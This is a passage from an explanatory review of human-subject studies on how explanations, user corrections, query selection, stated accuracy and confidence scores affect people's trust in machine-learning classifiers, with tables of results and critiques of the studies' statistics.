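| Early-stage | Predictions | 2.80 | 3.83 | 2.71 |
| Early-stage | Explanations | 2.42 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Late-stage | Labels only | 3.00 | 4.18 | 2.25 |
| Late-stage | Predictions | 2.71 | 3.63 | 2.67 |
| Late-stage | Explanations | 2.99 | 3.35 | 3.14 |

The trust and satisfaction figures in the second row correct what looks like a printing error. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023), a dissertation that reprints the study, gives 3.83 for trust and 3.69 for satisfaction, but a draft of the original paper gives 2.80 for trust. The draft lists satisfaction and engagement separately, while the later analysis combined them. Combining the draft's averages reproduces the other five satisfaction figures almost exactly and gives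 3.83 for this row, so that number almost certainly belongs in the satisfaction column. The correction matters because a trust rating of 3.83 would mean that people who saw predictions trusted the model over a point less when it was better.

With explanations, trust was 0.57 points higher for the late-stage model than for the early-stage one, while with labels only it was 0.14 points lower. Ghai and colleagues estimated the difference between these changes, which is the interaction between stage and explanation, at 0.70 (standard error 0.31, p = 0.03). When people saw predictions without explanations, trust hardly changed, falling from 2.80 to 2.71.

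People trusted the good, late-stage model about equally with explanations (2.99) and with labels only (3.00). They trusted the early-stage model less when they saw its explanations.

People who reported no knowledge of AI seem to have needed the explanations most. Their trust was exceptionally high and varied a lot with labels only, and was lower with explanations. Without explanations, they had little to judge the model by except their own performance, which the program reported after every ten queries. This may have misled them, because labels-only participants gave correct labels 67% of the time for the early-stage model but only 54% for the late-stage one, whose queries were harder.

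Contrary to the researchers' expectation, satisfaction was lowest with explanations. It fell only among people low in need for cognition (interaction 0.54, standard error 0.26, p = 0.05), who may have found the chart tedious. Another possible reason given in the draft is that the chart showed people the limitations and slow progress of the model they were trying to teach.

Average workload was highest with explanations, but the increase appeared only among people with some knowledge of AI (interaction 1.30, standard error 0.59, p = 0.04). Ghai and colleagues suggest that these people examined the charts more carefully. If so, low workload among the others could mean that they skimmed. The workload result is less certain than the rest because the draft reported the opposite, with the highest workload for labels only. The draft's averages are roughly the later ones reversed on the five-point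 scale, so one analysis probably scored the answers backwards. The later direction is more likely to be right because both the paper's final version and the dissertation report it.

Neither satisfaction nor workload tracked the model's quality. With explanations, satisfaction was 3.31 for the early-stage model and 3.35 for the late-stage one, although trust rose by more than half a point. A developer choosing a display by satisfaction would have picked the labels-only one, which had the most satisfied users and the lowest workload. But those users' trust did not differ between a model that was right 80% of the time and one that was right 67% of the time.

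### Copying a model that is still learning

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It may do little harm when the model is good, but it is more dangerous during training, because the person's answers become the model's data. Suppose the invented customer, to whom the model gave a 40% probability of a high income, really earns $95,000. If the participant accepts the prediction of a low income, the program adds a wrong label to the training data. The model will then give the next manager like this one a lower probability, and the wrong prediction will look more certain.

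The experiment found signs of anchoring:

| Display | Agreement with early-stage model | Agreement with late-stage model | Correct labels, early | Correct labels, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.0% | 47.9% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Predictions | 58.3% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| Explanations | 62.9% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 55.0% |

Labels-only participants never saw the model's predictions, so their agreement with the model serves as a baseline. Participants who saw explanations agreed with the early-stage model 8 percentage points more often than the labels-only group, and with the late-stage model 12 points more often. Much of this difference may come from seeing the predictions, since agreement did not differ significantly between the predictions and explanations displays.

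Explanations affected people differently depending on their knowledge of the task, which the averages don't show. Ghai and colleagues measured this knowledge by scores on the practice cases. Compared with predictions alone, explanations made people with high scores label more accurately and people with low scores less accurately (interaction 0.67, standard error 0.29, p = 0.03). When less knowledgeable people agreed with the model, they were also wrong more often if they had seen an explanation (interaction −0.89, standard error 0.45, p = 0.05). A knowledgeable person can see that a bar in the explanation points the wrong way, but someone who knows little about incomes may treat the bar as a fact about them.

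Participants' ratings of the charts suggest the same weakness. On average, they rated the reasons for correct predictions higher than the reasons for wrong ones, so the charts did help to tell them apart. But among the predictions they accepted, their ratings did not differ between correct and wrong ones. Over-reliance happens when people accept wrong predictions, and in those cases the charts gave them no usable warning.

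None of this measurably harmed the models. The early-stage model gained between 12 and 14 points of accuracy with every display, and the differences between displays were well within chance. The 20 new labels could hardly have harmed the late-stage model, because they were only 9% of its total. The experiment was too short to show whether harm from anchoring builds up over hundreds of labels.

Later evidence on a fixed model supports the concern. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), 1,200 people identified species in images. Those who saw a model's predictions with explanations were not significantly more accurate than those who saw the predictions alone, but they copied the model more often, even when it was wrong. They also labelled no better afterwards without help, so the explanations had not taught them the task. People who start a labelling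 job knowing little may therefore still be prone to anchoring at the end.

Ghai and colleagues propose either asking for the person's own label before showing the prediction, or showing a few important features without the prediction. The first option is easy to build, but it would lose some of the benefit of showing predictions, because checking an answer can be less work than producing one.

### Was trust at the right level?

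Trust moved in the right direction, but the experiment cannot establish whether it was too high or too low, because a rating of 2.99 out of 5 has no equivalent in percentage accuracy. The accuracy figures are also less informative than they look, because a program that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time without any training. That is the share of people in this dataset who are usually counted as low earners. Ghai and colleagues do not report the share, though their results imply that it lies between about 67% and 83%. Compared with the 76% baseline, the late-stage model was only about 4 points better, and the early-stage model was about 12 points worse.

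But a constant guess would never find a high earner, and finding them was presumably the system's purpose. The F1 score gives a rough idea of how each model did, because it combines the share of high earners a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. If 24 of every 100 customers are high earners, then at the end of training with explanations, the early-stage model would have flagged about 45 customers per 100, 16 of them correctly. The late-stage model would have flagged about 24, 14 of them correctly. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, since the late-stage model found slightly fewer high earners.

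How much to trust the late-stage model depends on its use. Ten wasted emails in 24 hardly matter if the company is sending a brochure to likely high earners, but the model is not good enough if the company plans to send a salesperson to each address. The questionnaire asked about trust in using the model to classify customers without specifying how serious a mistake would be, so a rating near the middle of the scale could be appropriate for only one of these uses.

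The cases participants saw could also misrepresent the model's overall accuracy, as in the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, but here the method of choosing cases created the difference. The program queried the customers whose predicted probabilities were closest to 50%. If those probabilities were roughly accurate, the model was right on about half of the queried customers at either stage. Even someone who knew every correct answer would have counted about 10 correct predictions out of 20 for both models. It may therefore have been reasonable for the trust of people who saw only predictions to stay flat.

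Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, define a measure of this distortion, which they call narrative bias:

narrative bias = average error on the queried cases − true error of the final model

If both models had an error of 50% on the queried customers, narrative bias would be about 50 − 20 = +30 points for the late-stage model and 50 − 36 = +14 points for the early-stage one. Both models would look worse than they were, and the difference would be larger for the better model.

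Popordanoska and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the queried cases make a model look better than it is. A model can be confidently wrong about a whole group of cases, and uncertainty sampling will then skip that group. They built an artificial dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. After 140 queries, the program was still choosing cases near the red clusters it had already found, where the model did well. It ignored the other clusters, so neither the queries nor their explanations would have revealed the errors there. If a model is wrong on 5% of the queried cases and 20% of all cases, its narrative bias is −15 points, and a trainer who judges it by the queried cases will trust it too much.

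If the queried predictions were about equally good at both stages, people with explanations must have noticed something else, most likely the coefficients. These belong to the whole model, so the chart can improve even when the program keeps choosing cases that the model gets right half the time. Some comments fit this account. One participant who taught the late-stage model first noticed that the reasons got worse with the second model, and another noticed that the weight of the same job kept changing. Such remarks made up only 5 of the 142 comments with usable feedback.

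This would support using explanations, because they would give people information that the predictions could not. But explanations might still fail, because people can judge whether a model's reasons look sensible, and a model whose reasons look sensible may be inaccurate. In this experiment, the late-stage model was more accurate and probably also looked more sensible. A firmer test would include an inaccurate model with sensible-looking coefficients, to see whether trust depended on how sensible the model looked or how accurate it was.

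The experiment also did not test the simplest alternative to an explanation, which is showing participants the model's test accuracy. The program calculated this after every answer but did not display it. Telling participants that the two models scored 64% and 80% might have separated their trust in the models at least as well as the charts did, with less reading. Ghai and colleagues object that a good test score does not show whether a model will work in the real world or treat groups fairly. This objection supports showing explanations alongside the score, but people may still need the score to judge overall accuracy.

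### How much weight the result can bear

With 12 people per display, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction on trust runs from about 0.1 to 1.3 points, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Statistically significant estimates from an experiment this small can also be too large. Given the standard error, only an estimate above about 0.6 points would have been significant, so a true effect of 0.35 would have reached significance only if chance had nearly doubled the estimate.

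The number of tests is another reason for caution. For each outcome, Ghai and colleagues first tested whether the display's effect depended on four factors: the stage of the model, task knowledge, AI experience and need for cognition. They compared two displays with a third, so there were eight of these interactions per outcome, or 24 across trust, satisfaction and workload. They then removed the interactions that were not significant, which tends to make the remaining ones look stronger. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one of the 24 being significant would be about 71%.

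Five of the 24 tests reached p = 0.05 or lower, compared with about one expected by chance, so some of the effects are probably real. None would remain significant after a strict correction for 24 tests, which would require p below about 0.002. The effect of stage on trust deserves the most confidence, since it was a specific prediction of the study. The effects of AI experience deserve much less, because only 11 of the 36 participants reported no knowledge of AI, or about four per display, and two or three unusual people could have produced the pattern.

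The late-stage model was also artificial in ways that matter for trust. The program had answered its first 200 queries from the census records. A person would have needed over half an hour to answer them, at the minimum of ten seconds each. She might then have been bored, or might have trusted the model more because of the work she had put in. Participants gave correct labels only 54% to 67% of the time, so a model trained on their answers might never have reached 80%.

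More fundamentally, participants compared two models instead of watching one improve. They rated each model once, after its 20 queries, and had no reason to carry trust over from one to the other. The experiment therefore tested whether people's trust differs between a weak model and a stronger one. It did not test whether people revise their trust as their own model slowly improves, which is harder because they have no second model for comparison and each change is small.

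### What later research has added

No published experiment appears to have repeated this comparison, with people training a model at two stages both with and without explanations. The term "explainable active learning" also has another meaning. *XAL*, a later paper on classifying text, uses the same abbreviation for a method in which a language model generates explanations and the program looks for cases it cannot explain well. The method aims to produce a more accurate classifier from few labels and does not consider people's trust.

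Research on people who check an AI's labels is relevant to whether a bad start leaves a lasting impression. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked values that an AI had extracted from tables of emissions data. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how they handled the next seven. This is more encouraging than the older automation study that Lee and See cite, in which early unreliability depressed trust even after the machine improved. People may have judged each screen afresh, in which case a weak early model would do no lasting damage. But *Bias in the Loop* measured how people checked the labels, and their trust could have changed without visibly affecting their work.

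*Bias in the Loop* also found that people's attitudes to AI influenced how they responded to its labels, even though the task had objectively correct answers. Participants had a weak tendency to report too few errors, apparently to save effort. Like anchoring, this would leave some of the model's mistakes in the data.

Giving feedback may itself affect trust, regardless of what the system displays. Ghai and colleagues' experiment could not isolate this effect because every participant gave feedback. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports that people who corrected an image-recognition system in more detail judged it more negatively.

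### Deciding when to stop labelling

Ghai and colleagues suggest that explanations could help a trainer decide when to stop training, because her trust would rise as the model improved. They did not ask anyone to make that decision, and there are reasons to doubt that trust would be a good guide to when to stop.

A trainer's trust in a model should depend on how accurate it is now, but to decide when to stop labelling, she needs to estimate how much additional labels would improve it. In the experiment, 20 more labels added about 12 points to the accuracy of the early-stage model and almost nothing to that of the late-stage one. Two models might both be right 80% of the time, though one has stopped improving and the other still gains a point with every ten labels. A well-calibrated trainer would trust them equally but stop labelling only for the first. If a model stops improving at 60%, its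 trainer should stop labelling and change the model, even if she doesn't trust it.

Individual trust ratings are also noisy. The reported standard error implies that the change in trust from the early-stage model to the late-stage one had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points across people. The average rise was 0.57 points, so roughly one person in four would trust the late-stage model no more than the early-stage one, even with explanations. A single trainer could therefore miss a difference that shows up in an average over 12 people.

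Agreement with the model would be an even worse signal of when to stop training. Under uncertainty sampling, the cases that remain late in training are the hard ones, and with every display, people agreed less often with the late-stage model than with the early-stage one. A trainer who waited for agreement to rise might therefore keep labelling long after the model had stopped improving. Anchoring on the model's predictions might instead lead a trainer to stop too soon.

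A better method is to set aside a random sample of cases, label them once and test the model on them at intervals. With 100 such cases and a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 4 percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to show an improvement from 64% to 80%, but too small to detect the last point or two. The method also requires 100 labels that do not train the model, which is a lot if training takes only 200.

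Explanations can show whether a model's reasons for its predictions are acceptable, which a test score cannot. Ghai and colleagues propose displaying how the model's logic has changed since earlier versions. If the coefficient for "never married" went from −1.0 to −0.7 and then stayed within 0.02 of that value for 50 labels, the trainer would have some evidence that the model had settled. The model could still be wrong about kinds of cases that the program never asked the trainer to label.

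Popordanoska and colleagues offer a way to search for such mistakes. Their program summarises the whole model in simple rules, usually between 5 and 30, and the person looks for cases where a rule is wrong. In simulations, this found most of the red clusters that uncertainty sampling had missed, but no real people took part. They acknowledge that reading rules for the whole model takes more effort than reading one explanation at a time. They suggest switching to the rules only occasionally, for instance when further queries no longer change the model much, which is also when a trainer would be thinking of stopping.

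## Asking users to correct the model

Users often notice a model's mistakes before its developers do, so many products let users correct them. A mail program has a "not spam" button, and a photo app lets people delete a wrong name tag. Developers can use these corrections as new training labels. But correcting a model may also change how much the user trusts it, even before any retraining.

### Why correcting might raise or lower trust

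We might expect users to trust a model more if they can correct it, because this gives them some control over it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could correct its errors. Users might also trust a model more if they feel heard. Psychologists studying decision-making teams found that members trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input, and less if the leader ignored it. A user may feel similarly ignored if her mail filter keeps repeating a mistake she has corrected three times.

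Trust might also fall, because correcting errors makes them memorable. Suppose a filter sorts 100 emails and gets 20 wrong. A user who takes 2 seconds to confirm each right answer and 10 seconds to fix each wrong one spends 160 seconds on the right answers and 200 on the wrong ones, so errors take more than half of her time even though they are only a fifth of the answers.

If being heard matters most, trust should depend on whether users believe the model learns from them, but if memory matters most, it should depend on how much work each correction takes, whatever happens to the model afterwards.

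### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt and colleagues showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs, with boxes around the faces that a program had supposedly detected. The researchers had actually placed the boxes, and they put errors in 18 of the 90 images. Everyone judged whether the boxes in each image were right. About half the participants also fixed the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and they believed the program would learn from this between rounds. The program's apparent accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

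People who fixed the errors thought the program less accurate and trusted it less, both by a little under half a standard deviation. This held whether the program improved or got worse. When asked, participants recognized the direction of change, but their trust at the end did not differ significantly between a program whose accuracy had risen to 90% and one whose accuracy had fallen to 70%. Similar trust was reasonable if they were rating the whole session, since everyone saw 18 errors, but not if they were deciding whether to rely on the program next.

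The people who fixed errors were also the only ones who expected the program to learn, so either factor could have lowered their trust. The same three researchers separated the two factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). They kept accuracy at 80% in every round and divided 107 people into four groups. Two groups only judged whether the program was right or wrong, and the other two corrected its boxes in detail. In each pair, one group heard that the program would update between rounds and the other did not, but the program never changed.

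According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. That was the result in 2020, but the new analysis is less clear:

| Outcome | Detailed correction compared with simple | Told that the program was learning |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | Lower, F = 3.71, reported p = 0.050 | No significant effect |
| Perceived change over the session | More negative, F = 3.95, p just under 0.05 | No significant effect |
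| Trust scale | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Only the effect on perceived change is statistically significant, and just barely. The effect on perceived accuracy narrowly missed the usual threshold, since an F of 3.71 corresponds to a p of about 0.057 with a sample of this size. Both differences are a little under 0.4 standard deviations, so it would be a mistake to accept one result and dismiss the other. The estimates people gave after each round also provide little support for the effect on perceived change. If those making detailed corrections had seen the program getting worse faster, their estimates should have fallen faster too, but they did not fall significantly faster.

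It would be equally wrong to conclude that detailed correction has no effect on trust, because an experiment with 107 people would miss an effect as large as the one in 2020 more than one time in three. The experiment is also not an independent check, because it reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, probably about half the participants. But each side of the main comparison contains one old group and one new one, so any general difference between the two waves of recruits should largely cancel out.

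Telling people that the program was learning made no detectable difference, which favours the explanation based on memory over the one based on being heard. But the deception only partly worked. Participants who were told that the program was learning rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at an average of 4.71 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.56, so perhaps four in ten were neutral or disagreed.

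### Corrections that are partly a matter of opinion

The 2026 paper also reports two experiments with text. A program classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each classification. Each passage had a definite subject, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words best indicate it. To give participants something to correct, the researchers altered how the program treated three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as evidence of history. The program classified 80% of passages correctly in each of three rounds of 15.

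One group gave no feedback, a second group corrected the verdicts and rated the words, and a third group did the same and also edited the list of words. Both groups that gave feedback were told that the program was learning, although again it was not.

The level of feedback had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or trust among 144 paid online workers (p = 0.39 and 0.43) or 94 computer science students (p = 0.42 and 0.23). The researchers suggest this is because fixing plain errors draws attention to the program's faults, while editing a list of words feels more like teaching it to think as the user does.

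That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The effect was borderline in one task and not significant in the other, so the two effects may not really differ. The texts also came with an explanation and the faces did not, so subjectivity was not the only difference between the tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly and that the explanations may have contributed.

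### Why perceived accuracy drifted

The clearest results in these three experiments are that perceived accuracy fell for the faces and rose for the texts between the first round and the last, although true accuracy was 80% throughout. Because true accuracy did not change, any consistent change in the estimates is an error, and the slope used earlier to compare versions is undefined, since calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The rise also occurred among people who gave no feedback on the texts, so correcting the model cannot be the main cause of the rise.

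A missed face is an obvious mistake, and a missing box doesn't show what went wrong. People may have become more aware of such errors as they accumulated. The word lists, by contrast, gave people reasons to consider, so they may have gradually adjusted their own idea of what identifies a history text and become more forgiving. The students' ratings of the words rose over the session, which fits this explanation. People probably didn't overlook the errors, because the researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of them.

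The order of the passages may also have mattered. All the online workers saw them in the same order, and the round accounted for about 17% of the variation in their estimates. It accounted for only about 4.5% among the students, for whom the researchers balanced the order. Much of the workers' apparent improvement could therefore have come from the particular passages in the later rounds, although the students also differed from the workers in other ways. For the faces, the round accounted for about 2% of the variation, and the paper doesn't mention balancing the order. A few glaring errors near the end might have caused the fall.

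The 2026 paper describes these drifts as changes in trust over time. But participants answered the trust questions only once, at the end, so the experiments tracked only changes in perceived accuracy.

### Explanations without a way to act on them

An explanation may reveal a fault that the user cannot fix. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), tested whether this makes matters worse. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email into messages about hockey or baseball, and reviewed a model's labels for 20 of them. Half saw the three words that most influenced each label. A third of the participants gave no feedback, a third gave the correct label, and a third gave the three words that should count. The model did not change during the session, but participants who gave feedback were told that the model would learn from it afterwards. Smith-Renner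 and colleagues ran the experiment once with a weak model (76.5% accuracy on test emails) and once with a strong one (94.4%), recruiting 180 people each time.

With the weak model, explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, while both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Neither effect depended significantly on the other, so trust was lowest and frustration highest when people saw the model's poor reasons and could not correct them.

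People who suggested words trusted the weak model more than people who gave no feedback, but thought it less accurate. This may be because the accuracy question was about whether the model could tell the two sports apart, while the trust question was about using it on the boss's email in future. People who suggested words also expected more improvement than people who gave no feedback.

Their optimism was justified, since the weak model's average accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words when the researchers applied the feedback afterwards. The extra trust was warranted for the updated model, but not for the version people had used.

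With the strong model, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant overall effect on trust. Asking users for words without showing them the model's own did lower trust, compared with neither asking nor showing. Perhaps people found it odd to correct reasoning they could not see. As in the explainable active learning experiment, explanations seem to have hurt trust mainly when the model was weak, although nobody directly tested the difference between the weak and strong models.

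These results support the idea that being heard matters more strongly than the face experiment does. All participants gave the researchers the right label for each email, including those who gave the model no feedback. Correcting labels therefore took little extra work, and the main difference was that the model would learn from the answers. The face-detection participants may have responded differently because they saw no improvement after two supposed updates. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in 2020 even people whose program did improve didn't trust it more.

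Many people expected the model to improve without feedback. Of the 60 who gave the weak model no feedback, 47% thought it would do better on new emails, and only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. One participant wrote that "these programs get better as they function." The same belief could have contributed to the rising estimates among people who gave no feedback on the textbook passages.

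### Which cases the user sees

Uncertainty sampling sends people the cases that a model classifies with the least confidence. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada et al., 2020) tested whether this affects people's trust after training ends. The 605 participants checked a simulated classifier's labels on 25 blurred photographs of dogs, waited for a supposed update, and then judged its labels on 25 more. Five query policies determined which photographs people saw during training, but the second 25 came from the same mix for everyone.

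| Photographs during training | Labels changed afterwards | Trust rating for each image (1–7) | Trust at the end (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low confidence | 22% | 5.23 | 3.98 |
| Low to high confidence | 18% | 5.62 | 4.46 |
| Random | 17% | 5.68 | 4.50 |
| High to low confidence | 17% | 5.51 | 4.55 |
| All high confidence | 11% | 5.89 | 4.87 |

People who had trained on low-confidence photographs trusted the classifier least and changed its labels most. The analysis of label changes treated each person's 25 answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But in the final questionnaire, which each person answered once, trust was also lowest among people who had trained on low-confidence photographs and highest among those who had trained on high-confidence ones. Real active learning might have a stronger effect, because uncertainty sampling picks cases close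 to 50% confidence, while "low confidence" here meant anything below 79%.

Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest using other policies where long-term trust matters. But higher trust was not necessarily better. The classifier's chance of being right on each photograph equalled its confidence score. These scores averaged about 78%, so it should have been wrong on roughly 22% of the photographs. People who had trained on low-confidence cases changed 22% of the labels, while those who had trained on high-confidence cases changed half as many. The results do not show whether people changed the right labels, but the group with the least trust may have come closest to relying on the classifier the right amount.

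The researchers also varied how the classifier displayed its uncertainty during training. The seven displays included no information, a percentage, bar charts, scatter plots and a map of similar images. The display had no significant effect by itself, only in combination with the query policy. These combined effects are hard to interpret because each of the 35 combinations had only about 17 people. A follow-up, *Assessing User Trust in Active Learning Systems* (Thomas, Oh and Szafir, 2024), also studies query policies and uncertainty displays.

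The distortion can also grow as a person keeps labelling. *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification* (2022) describes an expert who estimates a classifier's accuracy from the documents she has labelled. With uncertainty sampling, her estimate is too low and keeps falling as she labels more, so she might abandon a project that would have worked. If she starts with documents she found through a keyword search, her first estimates will be too high.

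### Whether the order of mistakes matters

Even with a fixed set of cases, someone who sees the worst mistakes first might remain suspicious for the rest of the session. Earlier research had found this effect among users who could not correct the model. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), tested 713 people who could correct it. Each blurred photograph came with a box that supposedly showed which area had led a model to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

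In the first experiment, people judged 40 images, and the box was in the right place for 60% of them. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. When the box was wrong and the face was hard to find, people's boxes overlapped the model's by an average of 19% in the group with early errors and 24% in the other two. Early errors therefore made people slightly less willing to go along with a doubtful box. All three groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically, at about 3.1 out of 7.

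The second experiment had two sessions with a supposed model update in between. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. In the second, it was right 60% of the time for everyone, and the groups did not differ significantly in their agreement with the model or their ratings of it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

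The groups may also never have formed different expectations. The researchers checked this by comparing agreement in the first session, but agreement was bound to be higher where more of the boxes were right. People could also look for the face themselves in every photograph, so they had little need for a general opinion of the model. Users who cannot easily check a new version's answers might rely much more on their opinion of the old one.

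### Designing a correction interface

How much detail to ask users for depends mainly on how much it would improve the model. In the email experiment, suggesting words improved accuracy by 2.6 points more than correcting labels. That gain could justify the extra effort for this model, which was trained on only 16 emails, but a mature model might gain much less. An interface that asks for words should also show the words the model used, because users trusted even the strong model less when they were asked for words but not shown the model's.

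Developers who show people a weak model's reasons should let them correct those reasons, but not just to raise trust. In the email experiment, adding corrections raised participants' trust in the weak model before it had learned anything from them. A correction button that did nothing would probably have the same effect, at least until users noticed. The 2026 paper cites earlier research in which people who felt their feedback changed nothing were more frustrated than if they could not give any.

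The interface should therefore tell users whether the model learns from their corrections, and when. Many will otherwise assume that it does. After an update, the interface could report the result, for example "Corrections from users raised accuracy on our test emails from 76% to 84%." None of these experiments tested such messages, so a developer would have to check whether they bring users' estimates closer to the model's true accuracy.

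Choosing cases involves a trade-off between training the model efficiently and giving users a fair impression of it. Suppose the model is right on 50% of its uncertain cases and 80% of all cases. If 5 of every 25 queries are random and the rest are uncertain cases, the user will see about 14 right answers, or 56%, which is still far below 80%. Even if half the queries were random, she would see only 65%. A better approach would be to include a few random cases and display the model's score on those separately. At 5 random cases per session, the score would cover 100 cases after 20 sessions. Shuffling the cases within each session would also prevent errors from clustering at the start, though the order effect was small.

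The developer must also decide whether to require feedback. The experiments with faces and textbook passages required it from every participant assigned to give it, but most products make it optional. Optional feedback takes less effort, but people may report only the errors that annoy them, so the number of corrections is a poor guide to the model's error rate. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest learning from ordinary behaviour instead, such as which search results people click. This would spare users the work of correcting errors, but the researchers also warn that recommendations based on past choices can become narrower over time, possibly without the user noticing.

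## Choosing what to show users at launch

At launch, new users meet a finished model and have no experience of it. The team that built it can give them four kinds of information. For the mail filter, these might be:

- stated accuracy: "This filter sorts 80 out of 100 emails correctly."
- a confidence score for each email: "90% likely to be spam."
- an explanation of each verdict: "Flagged because of the word 'prize' and an unknown sender."
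- a known limit: "This filter often misjudges emails in Portuguese."

Stating a model's overall accuracy can correct a user's general level of trust, but it cannot show her which verdicts to reject. Confidence scores and explanations can in principle help her do this because they vary from email to email. Describing a known limit of the model can guide her on a whole group of emails at once, provided she can recognise which emails belong to that group.

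### Stated accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether telling people a model's accuracy affects their trust in it, and whether it still does once they have seen how the model performs. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. After the first 20, a screen showed how many predictions they and the model had each got right.

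| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Accuracy on the first 20 dates | Effect of stated accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Much smaller than before |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | None detected at 55%, clear at 100% |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Clear at every level |

In the first experiment, everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between groups came from the model's stated accuracy. Before the feedback screen, people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer more often if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. They switched at similar rates when it was 60%, 70% or not given. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, and a bonus for correct answers made no detectable difference.

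The third experiment showed that the accuracy on the feedback screen mattered too. Everyone saw the same predictions for the last 20 dates, but people switched to the model's answers more often if it had done better on the first 20.

Participants never learned which of the 20 predictions were wrong, so Yin and colleagues' "observed accuracy" was a second stated figure, this one about cases the participant had seen. A mail program could display a similar figure whenever users correct its verdicts.

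Twenty cases probably should not count for so much. A model that is right 90% of the time will get four or more out of 20 wrong in about 13% of runs, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against the stated figure. It will get nine or more wrong in fewer than one run in 10,000, so people who saw a score of 55% had good reason to disregard a stated 90%. They might have concluded that the speed daters in front of them differed from those in the test data. After any launch, users' cases can differ from the test cases in the same way, which makes the stated accuracy misleading.

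An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggests that people also compared the model with themselves. Their trust tended to rise if the model had outscored them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A user who sorts email badly might therefore trust a mediocre filter, which could be sensible if the filter still sorts better than she does.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence scores together. According to a later summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), both kinds of accuracy affected trust substantially, while confidence scores had little effect.

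Making an AI system's stated accuracy easier to understand may not be enough. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, explained accuracy through familiar analogies, which made the figure clearer but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but even after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI performed about as well as before, copying its answers would have raised their accuracy by about 26 percentage points. The more confident they were before seeing an answer, the less often they accepted one that contradicted their own.

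### Confidence on each case

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 records, eight from each of five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half also saw the model's confidence as a frequency, for instance that it was right 9 times out of 10 on similar people. The researchers had checked that these frequencies were accurate.

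When people couldn't see the model's confidence score, they switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the score made them switch clearly more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less often when it was below 60%. The score had the same effect on people who had to decide whether to delegate to the model before seeing its answer. It therefore brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability in individual cases.

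But the score did not make people's final answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues explain that people and the model were less accurate on the same records. The model was right 75% of the time and participants 65%, and the model was more accurate in every confidence band. The best simple policy was therefore to follow the model every time, even when its score was low, because people were even less likely to be right on those records. A high score did encourage people to switch to the model's answer, but on those records they usually agreed with it already. A confidence score is most useful when the user has information that the model lacks. For example, the owner of a mailbox might recognise a colleague's new address, and could check just the emails with low confidence scores.

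A score must also be accurate. Nizri and colleagues tested how much accuracy matters to users in two experiments. In one, 150 people saw a model's probability of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Everyone judged 20 cases and saw the outcome of each. Statistical correction had reduced the average gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies from about 9 points to 1 for rain, and from 6 to 1 for loans. People trusted the corrected and uncorrected models about equally, and followed their probabilities about equally closely when making decisions.

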